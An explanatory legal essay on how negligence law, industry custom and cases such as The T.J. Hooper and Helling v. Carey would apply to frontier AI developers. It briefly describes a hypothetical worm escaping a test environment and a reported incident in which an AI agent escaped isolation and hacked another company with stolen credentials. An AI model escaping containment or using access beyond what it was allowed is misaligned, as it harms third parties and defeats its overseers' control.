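# Industry custom and the state of the art as the negligence standard for AI developers

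## How negligence law decides whether a company was careful enough

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which an injured person can sue for money. In the United States and other common-law countries, a person or company that injures someone by failing to take reasonable care must pay for the injury. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same circumstances. The rule covers drivers, landlords and shipowners, as well as frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company accused of negligence often argues that it followed industry custom, meaning what companies in its line of business generally do.

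*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers at an AI company are assessing a new model and prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines, causing significant property damage. If we add that the company proves at trial that its test environment and monitoring matched those of every rival, does it have a defense?

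A jury may count a company's compliance with industry custom in its favor and still find the company careless, because a whole industry's practices can fall short of reasonable care. Lawyers trace this principle to *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 tugboat case.

Something close to the hypothetical has since happened. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California's attorney general sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not on negligence. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone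 (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That was a comment to a reporter, not a legal defense, but both sides' positions would carry over easily to a negligence suit. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and a plaintiff suing for negligence would try to prove much the same thing.

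### What the plaintiff has to prove

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, and that the plaintiff has to show the claim is more likely true than not. These rules are mostly state common law, which judges develop case by case, so the wording and some of the results vary from state to state, though the core does not. California is the natural example here because its attorney general and many private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI in the state's courts.

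Duty is seldom in dispute. A company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the owner of an infected computer can sue the developer without having a contract with it. California has written this general duty into its Civil Code, and its courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. One important exception concerns people who lose money without any injury to their bodies or property. A firm whose machines the worm wrecked could sue, but a firm that only lost orders because its supplier's machines were down probably could not. Because of this exception, Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent has no claim against the developer under existing negligence law. Ramakrishnan wants courts to change that. Courts also hesitate to find a duty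 when the immediate wrongdoer is a third party. They have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid licenses. A developer could seek a similar ruling when a customer misuses its model, but it would have more difficulty getting one for a worm that its own researchers asked for.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and it is here that evidence about rivals' practices does most of its work.

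Causation has two parts. First, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. The company in the worm case could answer that the stricter containment its critics propose would have failed too, a serious argument if the worm used a flaw that nobody knew about. Second, the injury must be close enough to the breach that it is fair to hold the company responsible. That usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Choi therefore gives little weight to the argument that an unpredictable model is an independent actor that breaks the causal chain. California has barred a version of that argument. Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 statute, AB 316, prevents defendants from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

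Finally, someone must have suffered an actual injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but nobody has a negligence claim. Similarly, an entire industry could run weak test environments for years without facing a negligence suit, and no court would examine its custom until someone was injured.

### Judge and jury

In California, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, because duty is a question of law. The pattern jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), therefore omits duty and lists three things the plaintiff must prove: that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

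The judge considers duty for a general category of cases, asking whether failures of this kind are likely enough to cause this kind of harm that the law should allow liability for them. The jury then considers what this defendant could have foreseen and what it did. The California Supreme Court insisted on this division in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), warning that judges who decided duty on the facts of a single case would "eliminate the role of the jury". The judge can still decide breach without the jury if the evidence is so one-sided that reasonable people could not differ about it.

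This division between judge and jury limits how much it helps a developer to prove that it took the same precautions as its rivals. To end the case before the jury decides it, the developer would have to persuade the judge that industry practice defines the legal standard, as accepted practice largely does for doctors, or that no reasonable juror could find a breach. Otherwise, the jury weighs that proof along with the other evidence. Its verdict decides only that case, and a jury in another state might reach a different conclusion about the same test environment.

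Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years or even decades. When they wrote in 2024, there was little if any case law on the liability of companies that build general-purpose frontier models. The rules described here therefore come from older industries, and how they apply to AI is partly a prediction.

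Proving breach could also become easier. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff should get to a jury without expert evidence about the developer's procedures. Courts already allow a similar inference in some ordinary accident cases under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A developer facing such an inference would have to present its own evidence of care, and its rivals' practices would be an obvious source.

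### The reasonable person

Jurors get very little guidance on what reasonable care is. Under the California instruction reprinted in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, they must decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The standard is objective, so a company that sincerely believed its containment was good enough is still in breach if a reasonably careful company would have known it was not.

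Choi describes the modern standard as a move from ordinary care, which is how people usually behave, to reasonable care, which is how they should behave. Custom is evidence of what companies usually do, but it is evidence of what they should do only to the extent that their habits are sensible. Choi writes that complying with industry standards is not enough if the entire industry lags behind acceptable levels of precaution.

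This objective standard also applies to beginners. The law holds a newly licensed teenager to the same standard as a professional race car driver, and on Choi's account an unpaid hobbyist who trains models must know what a reasonably prudent modeler would know, including commonly used techniques. Choi would not, however, expect the reasonable modeler to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. That allowance probably protects a frontier developer less, because jurors consider what a careful company would have done in the defendant's situation, and the developer's own staff may have produced the research.

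Choi also argues that jurors apply the standard less well where people do not broadly agree about proper conduct. Software is a discouraging precedent, because long efforts to define reasonable development practices have produced competing factions, with little evidence that any one approach is safer.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care more exactly comes from a case about a shipping accident. In January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when six broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Its attendant, known as a bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose. The owner sued over the damage, and the court had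 to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on three variables, and he put them into algebra. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

where P is the probability of the accident, L is the gravity of the injury if it happens, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. Hand did not confine the burden to money. A barge "must not be the bargee's prison", he wrote, and the bargee must be able to go ashore at times. But in a crowded wartime harbor, with barges constantly moving in and out, he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

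B is the burden of the precaution that the defendant omitted. In *Carroll Towing* that was the burden of keeping a bargee on board by day, not of giving up barges altogether. P × L is best read as the expected harm that the same precaution would have prevented. A jury applying this test to a frontier developer compares the burden of one omitted safeguard with the harm it would have averted, and does not have to decide whether the world would be better off without frontier models. If the safeguard is a delayed or restricted release, B includes the benefits lost in the meantime.

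Ramakrishnan illustrates this with an imaginary developer choosing among safety regimes to guard against a $200 billion catastrophe. If the developer adopts none of them, the risk of the catastrophe is 2%. The last two columns follow from Ramakrishnan's numbers.

| Safety regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Added cost over the previous step | Expected harm the step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
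| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step costs far less than the harm it prevents, so under the Hand formula a developer that stopped short of the comprehensive regime was negligent, even if every rival stopped at the basic regime. The comprehensive regime still leaves $200 million of expected harm, but the developer would not be negligent for failing to remove it if doing so would cost another $300 million.

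Real cases do not come with such numbers. Nobody can state the probability of an AI catastrophe to within half a percentage point, and expert witnesses would disagree far more about that probability (P) than about the burden of precautions (B). California's jury instructions on negligence do not contain the formula. It mainly helps lawyers and judges organize the argument about which precaution was missing, what it would have cost, and what it would have prevented.

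Hand left more room for custom than his algebra might suggest. He cited an 1843 decision that held the owners of a schooner liable when it broke loose with nobody aboard, even though leaving vessels unattended was the custom in that harbor. But he did not decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and said this might be a situation "where custom should control."

### Strict liability and product liability

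Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care, so proof that it was as careful as its rivals would not be a defense. Product liability applies to makers and sellers of defective products and combines strict rules with rules that resemble negligence, in a mix that varies by state. It is unsettled whether AI models count as "products".

The liability rule can affect how careful a company has reason to be. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a catastrophe that causes $200 billion in harm. Under strict liability, the company would lose all its assets in a catastrophe, whatever precautions it had taken. Moving from the basic to the advanced regime would cost $40 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million (half a percent of $5 billion), so a company that considered only money would not upgrade. Under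 negligence, the advanced regime might free the company from liability if a jury found that regime reasonable. That would save it an expected $50 million, more than the upgrade's $40 million cost. Ramakrishnan also sees an incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on these figures it is too weak, because the company would spend $190 million to avoid the same $50 million expected loss. If juries accepted the basic regime because everyone used it, the company would have no legal reason to upgrade.

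Negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that "clearly applies" to AI developers under existing law, according to Ramakrishnan. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list. Product liability is less certain because, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts ruled that models are products, product liability would leave gaps because it centers on commercial sale and distribution. The company in the worm case, for example, never sold the worm or the model to anyone. Whether or not a model is a product, negligence covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others, including testing a model in a laboratory, storing it on a badly guarded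 server from which thieves take it, and giving it away for free.

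## Industry custom as evidence of reasonable care

The best-known statement of the rule on industry custom is one paragraph of *The T.J. Hooper*, a decision about two sunken coal barges. The two courts that heard the case disagreed about what the industry's custom was, and this affects how useful the decision is as a precedent for other industries.

### The tugs and their radios

On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on the route before New York. The wind rose the next morning, and by noon both tows were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each line began to leak, and its pumps failed. The tugs rescued the crews, and both barges sank on March 10.

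Four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, had left Virginia the same afternoon, and all four took shelter at the breakwater on March 8. The three of their masters who testified had all heard radio weather reports that day. The government broadcast forecasts twice a day from Arlington, Virginia. The morning forecast was for the wind to shift to the east and southeast and increase, and the evening forecast was worse. The *Hooper*'s master had his own radio aboard, but it was practically useless before the tug left port. The master of the *Montrose* had a homemade set that worked little better. Neither heard a forecast. At trial the master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have gone into the breakwater if he had, and the master of the *Hooper* said "quite likely", though he later qualified the answer.

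In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* (1931), the owners of the coal and of the barges sued, and the tugs' owner denied any fault. The trial judge, Coxe, found that the barges were unfit for sea, since one carried too much coal and the other had leaked a foot or more a day before it sailed. He did not blame the tug masters for their reading of the sky and the barometer, so the claim against the tugs depended on whether their owner should have supplied working radios. No statute required radios on the tugs, because the federal radio law covered only steamers that carried fifty or more people. Coxe held that the owner had a duty to supply them anyway, and the Second Circuit affirmed in 1932. Each tug shared liability with its barge for the lost coal, and the tugs' owner had to pay half the value of the barges.

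Learned Hand wrote the appeal opinion fifteen years before he expressed negligence as a formula in *Carroll Towing*. His reasoning, which Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* reprints in full, already resembles that formula. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. The danger was serious because a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges has little power to maneuver, and its crew had no other way to learn of distant weather.

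### Two findings about one custom

Coxe thought that radios were already customary. One of his main witnesses was Captain Powell, master of a tug that had sheltered, whom the defense had called. Powell testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had radios and that his own company supplied one to each of its seagoing tugs. Coxe concluded that radio use was so extensive "as to amount almost to a universal practice". He conceded that many of the sets belonged to the masters. (His opinion is inconsistent about Powell's tug. He reports that its owner equipped it and then, a few lines later, that its radio was the master's personal property.)

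Hand read the same evidence and wrote that it was "not fair to say" that carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs. He found that only one line did so and that the others relied on their crews, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all."

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever had bought it, while Hand counted owners that supplied one. Both could be right if nearly every tug had a radio and nearly every owner left the crew to supply it. In that case the *Hooper*'s owner followed the custom of owners and still ended up with a worse-equipped tug than most. The same difficulty would arise in the worm case if every developer tested its models in an isolated environment but only one hired outsiders to check the isolation, because each side would describe the custom at the level of detail that helped its case.

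Hand then considered whether it was a complete answer that the business had not yet generally adopted radios. He admitted that some courts, including his own, had written as if it were. But he held that common prudence, though usually reasonable, was never the measure of reasonable prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. Some precautions were so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." He then set this point aside, writing that there was "no custom at all" about receivers and that when some in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right "and the others too slack."

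So Hand did not strictly need his famous sentences to decide the case. Later courts adopted them, although they could have dismissed them as a passing remark. Go Syfert, a case-law site, counts 381 citations across 89 courts, 67 of them in the past 25 years.

*The T.J. Hooper* was also an admiralty case, so a judge tried it without a jury. When Hand wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required", he meant judges. Coxe decided the case at trial, and the three judges on appeal felt free to describe the facts differently. In an ordinary negligence suit, the jury usually decides what reasonable care required. A frontier developer would probably find jurors harder to predict than a judge like Coxe, and could expect less help on appeal, because appeals courts have little freedom to replace a jury's view of the evidence with their own.

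### The rule before and after 1932

Some American courts once treated custom as the test of negligence. In the Pennsylvania case *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), a railroad regularly carried standard-gauge car bodies on narrow-gauge trucks (the wheeled frames underneath), and its crews used hardwood blocks and telegraph wire to make them fit. According to LexPlug's *Titus v. Bradford, B. & K. R. Co*, a summary for law students, the brakeman whose death led to the suit had worked on such trains for five or six months. Mitchell, writing for the state's supreme court, found no evidence of negligence because the plaintiff's own witnesses agreed that the practice was regular.

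Pennsylvania judges applied this strictly because they distrusted juries. In 1897 the state's Superior Court repeated that the ordinary usage of the business was "the unbending test of negligence" in methods, machinery and appliances, and treated *Titus* as binding. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania explained in 1891, in a case about a worker with seventeen years' experience who died in a collision, that a jury free to condemn an established method would "dictate the customs and control the business of the community". The judges also thought that experienced workers knew the risks of the job.

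The United States Supreme Court took the other view in *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), which Hand cited. Behymer, a brakeman, was on top of icy freight cars when the train jerked to a stop. His trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railroad wanted the judge to rule that Behymer could not recover if the crew had handled the train in the usual way. The judge instead asked the jury whether the crew had used ordinary care, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes approved. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," he wrote, but reasonable prudence fixes the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. Hand's paragraph in *The T.J. Hooper* explains this rule more vividly but adds little law.

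Custom can help plaintiffs as well as defendants, as in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). A tenant was badly cut when the glass door of his bathtub enclosure shattered. The door was ordinary glass, and he offered evidence that shatterproof materials had been in common use for such enclosures since the 1950s. According to the extracts in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, an intermediate court dismissed his claim, holding that the landlord had no duty to replace the glass without earlier notice of the danger. New York's highest court disagreed, holding that the custom was enough for a jury to find negligence if the jury was satisfied that the custom was itself reasonable. It still ordered a new trial, because the first jury had heard about statutes that did not cover the tenant's older door.

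The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, restated the rule in section 13 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*. Complying with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent but does not rule out a finding of negligence. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence but does not require that finding.

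Under California's pattern jury instruction on custom or practice, CACI No. 413, jurors may consider custom in deciding whether someone acted reasonably, but only as one factor. They should also consider whether the custom itself is reasonable, because "Following a custom or practice does not excuse conduct that is unreasonable." If the worm case went to trial in California, the developer's lawyer could present evidence of what the other laboratories did, but the judge would also read this instruction to the jury.

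### Epstein's criticism

Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) that Hand had misdescribed the tug business and that earlier courts often had good reason to follow custom. Epstein would let custom settle the question of care when the injured person and the defendant had a contract and had not agreed otherwise. On that view, *Titus* was defensible because the brakeman had taken a job whose methods he could see.

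The trial record largely supports Epstein on the history. If 90 percent of the tugs carried radios, and all three of the sheltering masters who testified had heard the forecasts, the industry was not lagging, but the *Hooper*'s owner was. Hand himself found that practice was divided, not that neglect was universal. Readers easily miss this because they usually know the case only from his opinion, which is often abridged. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a handout for an economics course, for example, includes the passage on lagging industries but not Coxe's finding that nearly all coastwise tugs used radios.

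*The T.J. Hooper* is not an example of a court condemning a whole industry. Its rule, that custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive, does not depend on the tugs' equipment. *Behymer* laid down the same rule 29 years earlier in a case where the custom was undisputed, and *Trimarco*, the Restatement and the California instruction would all stand even if the *Hooper* had carried a working radio.

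Epstein's argument about contracts is a more serious challenge, though a limited one. It fits *The T.J. Hooper* quite well, because the barge owner had hired the tugs and the coal owners had hired the barges, so each could have asked about radios. The people whose computers the worm infected had no dealings with the developer and no chance to bargain over containment, so even a court that accepted Epstein's view would have no reason to hold them to the laboratories' custom. A business customer that had negotiated a contract with the developer would be in a weaker position.

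### Departing from custom and complying with it

Section 13 treats departure from industry custom and compliance with it almost alike, but in practice departure usually hurts a defendant more than compliance helps, because the two prove different things.

If all the other frontier developers tested dangerous models only on machines with no outside connection, and the company in the worm case did not, the plaintiff can use that fact to prove that the precaution was feasible and affordable. The other companies used it, paid for it and stayed in business. The plaintiff can also use it to prove that the danger was known, or at least that the defendant could have learned of it by looking at its rivals. The New York court gave much the same reasons in *Trimarco* for letting the jury hear about safety glass, and added that a practice need not be universal if it is fairly well defined in the same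 line of business. In terms of the Hand formula, the plaintiff has shown that the burden was bearable and that others thought the risk worth guarding against. To establish breach, the plaintiff mostly still has to show that the missing precaution was aimed at this kind of accident.

Now suppose that no developer disconnected its machines. The defendant can argue that the precaution was impractical, that it cost too much, or that nobody had foreseen the danger, and a jury may well believe one of these explanations. But the custom is equally consistent with an industry that knew of the danger and preferred not to spend the money, particularly if most of the harm would fall on strangers. The custom alone does not show which explanation is right. The plaintiff can use other evidence to show this, such as expert testimony on the precaution's cost, a published warning, or an engineer's email from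 the year before.

Evidence of a shared problem can also help both sides. After the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI spokesperson described the problem as one that every major laboratory had identified. In a negligence trial, that statement would support the company's argument that containment was hard for everybody, but it would also be strong evidence that the company knew about the risk, which is often the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove.

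Neither compliance with custom nor departure from it is conclusive. A company that departs from custom can argue that its own method was just as safe, which is why section 13 counts only departures that increase risk. Compliance can be very persuasive when the plaintiff proposes no concrete alternative. Hand thought that in most cases reasonable prudence was in fact common prudence, and his exception probably never affects most defendants who follow a sensible custom. Courts treat medicine and some other professions differently, and a doctor who follows accepted practice has a much stronger defense.

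### How courts treat industry standards

There is little systematic evidence about how the rule works in real cases. The closest evidence for technology is a survey of cases about written standards, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026). Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", checked the results by hand, and kept 107 cases with a relevant discussion of industry standards. Written standards only partly overlap with custom, because a technical standard may record what companies already do or set out what a committee wishes they did.

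One author and a research assistant summarized the cases and wrote memos on the main issues, and the author drew up detailed outlines. They then gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and told it to look for further patterns and write a first draft of the survey and the part on AI, which the author revised. The article is unusually open about this and reprints some of the prompts, including a question about whether the model was making anything up and a statement that at least one citation was wrong, with a request to find an example.

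The article presents "collective and cumulative learning" as a quotation from *The T.J. Hooper*, but Hand did not write the phrase. Another footnote combines two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks* and *Church Insurance*, into one that does not exist. Readers should check each citation before relying on it. The general finding is more reliable, since it agrees with what courts and the Restatement have long held.

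The sample has other limits, most of which Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge. It is not comprehensive, it mixes states with different rules, and it is too small for statistical analysis. It mostly omits cases that settled early or ended in a verdict without a written opinion. Many of the decisions concern ladders, forklifts and similar products, not software. The article sorts the cases into types but does not count how often each side won, so its main conclusion, that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and noncompliance is rarely enough by itself, rests on Hurwitz and Lu's reading of the cases, not a measured rate.

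Within those limits, the cases fit the T.J. Hooper rule closely. In 2022, a federal court in Michigan treated industry standards as "mere evidence" in a maritime negligence suit against a power company, and a court in Washington State rejected the idea that regulations set the standard of care. A federal court in Georgia was willing to let jurors consider international machinery standards as one factor, but not to instruct them that a violation was automatically a breach. Defendants did best when the plaintiff had no safer alternative to point to, and plaintiffs when they could show that the standard was too lax or did not address the risk that caused the injury.

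The date of a standard also mattered. In a 2002 Mississippi case, the plaintiff relied on an electrical engineering standard published in 1975 to show what the industry knew in 1974, but the court held that this did not prove what was widely known a year before publication. In 2008, a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a standard that postdated the machine in question, because the plaintiff offered it only to show that a more stable design was possible. This distinction could come up in nearly every case involving AI developers, because their safeguards can change within months. A safeguard that rivals adopted in June is weak evidence of what a developer should have known the previous January, but it may be decent evidence of what the developer could have built then.

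Judges also looked at who wrote a standard and for whom. Some refused to let plaintiffs use workplace safety rules against a manufacturer, because the rules were addressed to employers. In a Wisconsin case, the record cast doubt on whether the committee behind a supposed consensus standard represented a broad cross-section of interests. A standard that a few AI companies wrote for themselves would be open to the same objection.

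Many of the disputes over industry standards were about evidence. Lawyers argued less about whether a standard defined reasonable care than about whether jurors should see it and whether an expert had applied it properly. Courts worried that an official-looking document would mislead jurors into treating it as the law. In Pennsylvania, a defendant in a product liability suit over a defective design may not show the jury that it complied with industry standards, because courts there reason that the evidence diverts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. California allows evidence of custom in such suits, but only for limited purposes, such as showing the cost and feasibility of another design. Courts normally admit the evidence in negligence suits, where the defendant's conduct is the issue.

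Legislatures can give standards much more force than judges do. A Texas statute gives carmakers that met the applicable federal safety standards a rebuttable presumption in their favor. A Michigan statute that the state's supreme court applied in 2003 went further and protected the makers of federally approved drugs almost completely. Compliance also tends to protect defendants against punitive damages, which courts reserve for conduct much worse than carelessness. That protection could be worth more to a large company than any help compliance gives it in contesting negligence.

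Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter lawsuits mainly as evidence presented by expert witnesses, and doubt that courts will treat them as safe harbors. They argue that custom deserves respect to the extent that it reflects accumulated experience, and that AI standards are arriving before much experience exists. They mention the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could show that it had a process for finding and handling risks, but it would still have to persuade jurors that the process had dealt sensibly with the risk that injured the plaintiff.

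### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, shows how little a standard can settle. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he took his eyes off the road to look for his dropped phone. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

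Before the trial, Tesla asked to rely on SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels. Its lawyers wanted to show that the system was only "level 2", which requires a human driver to supervise at all times. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the standard as unfairly prejudicial, but the judge refused. In August 2025 the jury still found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay more than $240 million.

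The verdict does not directly apply the T.J. Hooper rule, because the case was about defective design and inadequate warnings, and the driver's own carelessness was a large part of it. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much weight these jurors gave the standard. But J3016 is a set of definitions, and the most it could establish was that the driver was supposed to be watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had done too little to make sure drivers watched the road, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them not to.

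## When professional custom defines the standard

For most of the twentieth century, an American doctor who treated a patient as other doctors customarily did had met the standard of care, and a jury could not find the custom itself careless. Tug owners and carmakers had no such defense. Courts also apply this professional standard to lawyers and a few other occupations. Many courts have since moved away from it in medicine. Some legal scholars have asked whether it should cover the people who build AI. If it did, the company in the worm case might win by proving that its containment matched its rivals'.

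### How the standard works

In a traditional malpractice trial, unlike an ordinary negligence trial, the profession's customs set the standard of care, and jurors decide only what the custom was and whether the defendant departed from it. Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that, contrary to a common assumption, this standard is not necessarily higher than the one everyone else must meet, because a profession's customs may be stricter than a jury would demand in some respects and laxer in others.

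Plaintiffs therefore normally need an expert from the field to testify about the custom, unless the mistake is obvious to anyone, such as operating on the wrong leg. Many states also require a certificate of merit, signed by a member of the profession, before the claim can proceed. Where the profession is divided, a doctor may follow a school of thought that most colleagues reject. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters 2024) cites a 1953 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case because the experts disagreed about the best treatment. The court did not want a lay jury to decide a question "upon which the doctors are divided."

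Professional status also has disadvantages for defendants. Courts do not let professionals use client waivers to avoid malpractice claims, and Choi notes that the usual bar on suing for purely financial losses does not apply to malpractice. The customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might therefore have a claim if courts treated the agent's developer as a professional.

### Why courts deferred to doctors

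Judges doubted that jurors could evaluate medicine. Missouri's highest court wrote in 1937 that juries should not be "turned loose" to condemn a method that the most skillful surgeons uniformly used. In 2020, the American Law Institute made the milder argument that jurors can more easily compare a professional's work with standard practice than decide whether the work was reasonable.

Judges and scholars also trusted doctors to put their patients ahead of their income. In a 1985 suit against Volkswagen, the Arizona Supreme Court reasoned that professions set their standards "with primary regard to the protection of the public" rather than profit, and for that reason it refused to let the customs of automotive engineers define their standard of care. Licensing supports the argument, because a profession that controls who may practice and can expel members offers some protection against bad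 practice even when juries do not.

Another argument rests on contract. Patients choose their doctors and pay them, and in return can fairly expect the skill that doctors normally have. Epstein defends custom between tug owners and the people who hired them on similar grounds. The argument is weaker for patients than for coal merchants, because few patients can judge the quality of the care they are buying.

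Peters and Choi disagree about how the exception arose. Peters writes that doctors faced the ordinary negligence rule at the start of the twentieth century and gained the power to set their own standard as their social status rose. Choi writes that courts created the exception when medicine and law had little prestige and were weak from infighting. Choi thinks courts deferred because jurors would too readily blame the doctor or lawyer when a patient died or a client lost a case, which can happen even when the professional has done nothing wrong.

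If Peters is right, an occupation has to earn deference by being trustworthy, which AI companies would find hard to show today. If Choi is right, the nature of the work matters more than reputation. When the deference began is uncertain even in Peters's own work. *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (Peters 2002) traced it to the late nineteenth century, which fits Choi's account better.

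### Helling v. Carey

The most famous rejection of medical custom is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling got contact lenses for nearsightedness from two ophthalmologists in 1959. She went back to them repeatedly from 1963 on, and they attributed her eye problems to the lenses. In October 1968, one of them, Thomas Carey, measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which fluid drains poorly from the eye and the rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost essentially all her peripheral vision and much of her central vision. Carey testified that she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

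Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40. Carey put the incidence of glaucoma in that age group at about one in 25,000 or less, compared with 2 to 3 percent of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors, and an appeals court affirmed. The state supreme court reversed, quoting Holmes in *Behymer* and Hand in *The T.J. Hooper*. It held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law because they had not given a "simple, harmless pressure test" in time, and it ordered a new trial only on damages.

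Unlike *The T.J. Hooper*, *Helling* is a clear example of a court finding an entire profession's custom negligent. The defendants had followed an undisputed custom, and the judges did not leave the question of negligence to a jury.

The court's reasoning about cost is thin. It called the test relatively inexpensive but gave no price and did not calculate the total cost of testing. Ophthalmologists would have to test about 25,000 patients under 40 to find one with glaucoma. At an assumed $4 a test, that would be $100,000 for each case found, not counting follow-up on harmless high readings or repeat tests as patients aged. Saving a young woman's sight may well be worth that much, but the question is closer than the opinion suggests. The court reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 "is entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40, whereas under the Hand formula the rarity of a disease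 counts in the doctor's favor.

Justice Utter, writing for three judges, agreed with the result but thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call these doctors careless. He would have acknowledged that the court was imposing something close to strict liability, reasoning that an innocent patient should not bear a loss that a quick and harmless test could have prevented.

The legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that required malpractice plaintiffs to prove that the defendant had not exercised the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession." In *Gates v. Jensen*, a later glaucoma case, the same court held that the *Helling* rule had survived, although the statute had seemed to restore custom as the standard. Reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's usual practice. The word "possessed" left room for that reading,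 since doctors may have skills that they do not customarily use. The case for further testing was much stronger in *Gates* than in *Helling*, because the patient was 54, complained of blurring and gaps in her vision, and had severe myopia that doubled her risk of glaucoma.

### How medicine moved away from custom

Other states have taken positions similar to Washington's. In 2002, Peters counted eleven states and the District of Columbia that had expressly refused to equate reasonable care with medical custom, and nine more that asked what a "reasonable physician" would have done without discussing custom. Several decisions on Peters's list, from Colorado, Illinois, Nevada and the District of Columbia, concerned suppliers of blood, not individual doctors. In Colorado, following custom creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the plaintiff can rebut.

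By 2024, Peters was arguing that nearly half the states had abandoned the custom-based standard as a matter of law and that many others ignored it in practice. Trial judges often let experts say whether care was "acceptable" without asking what most doctors do, partly because the experts rarely know. One physician-lawyer has suggested that finding out would take a national survey.

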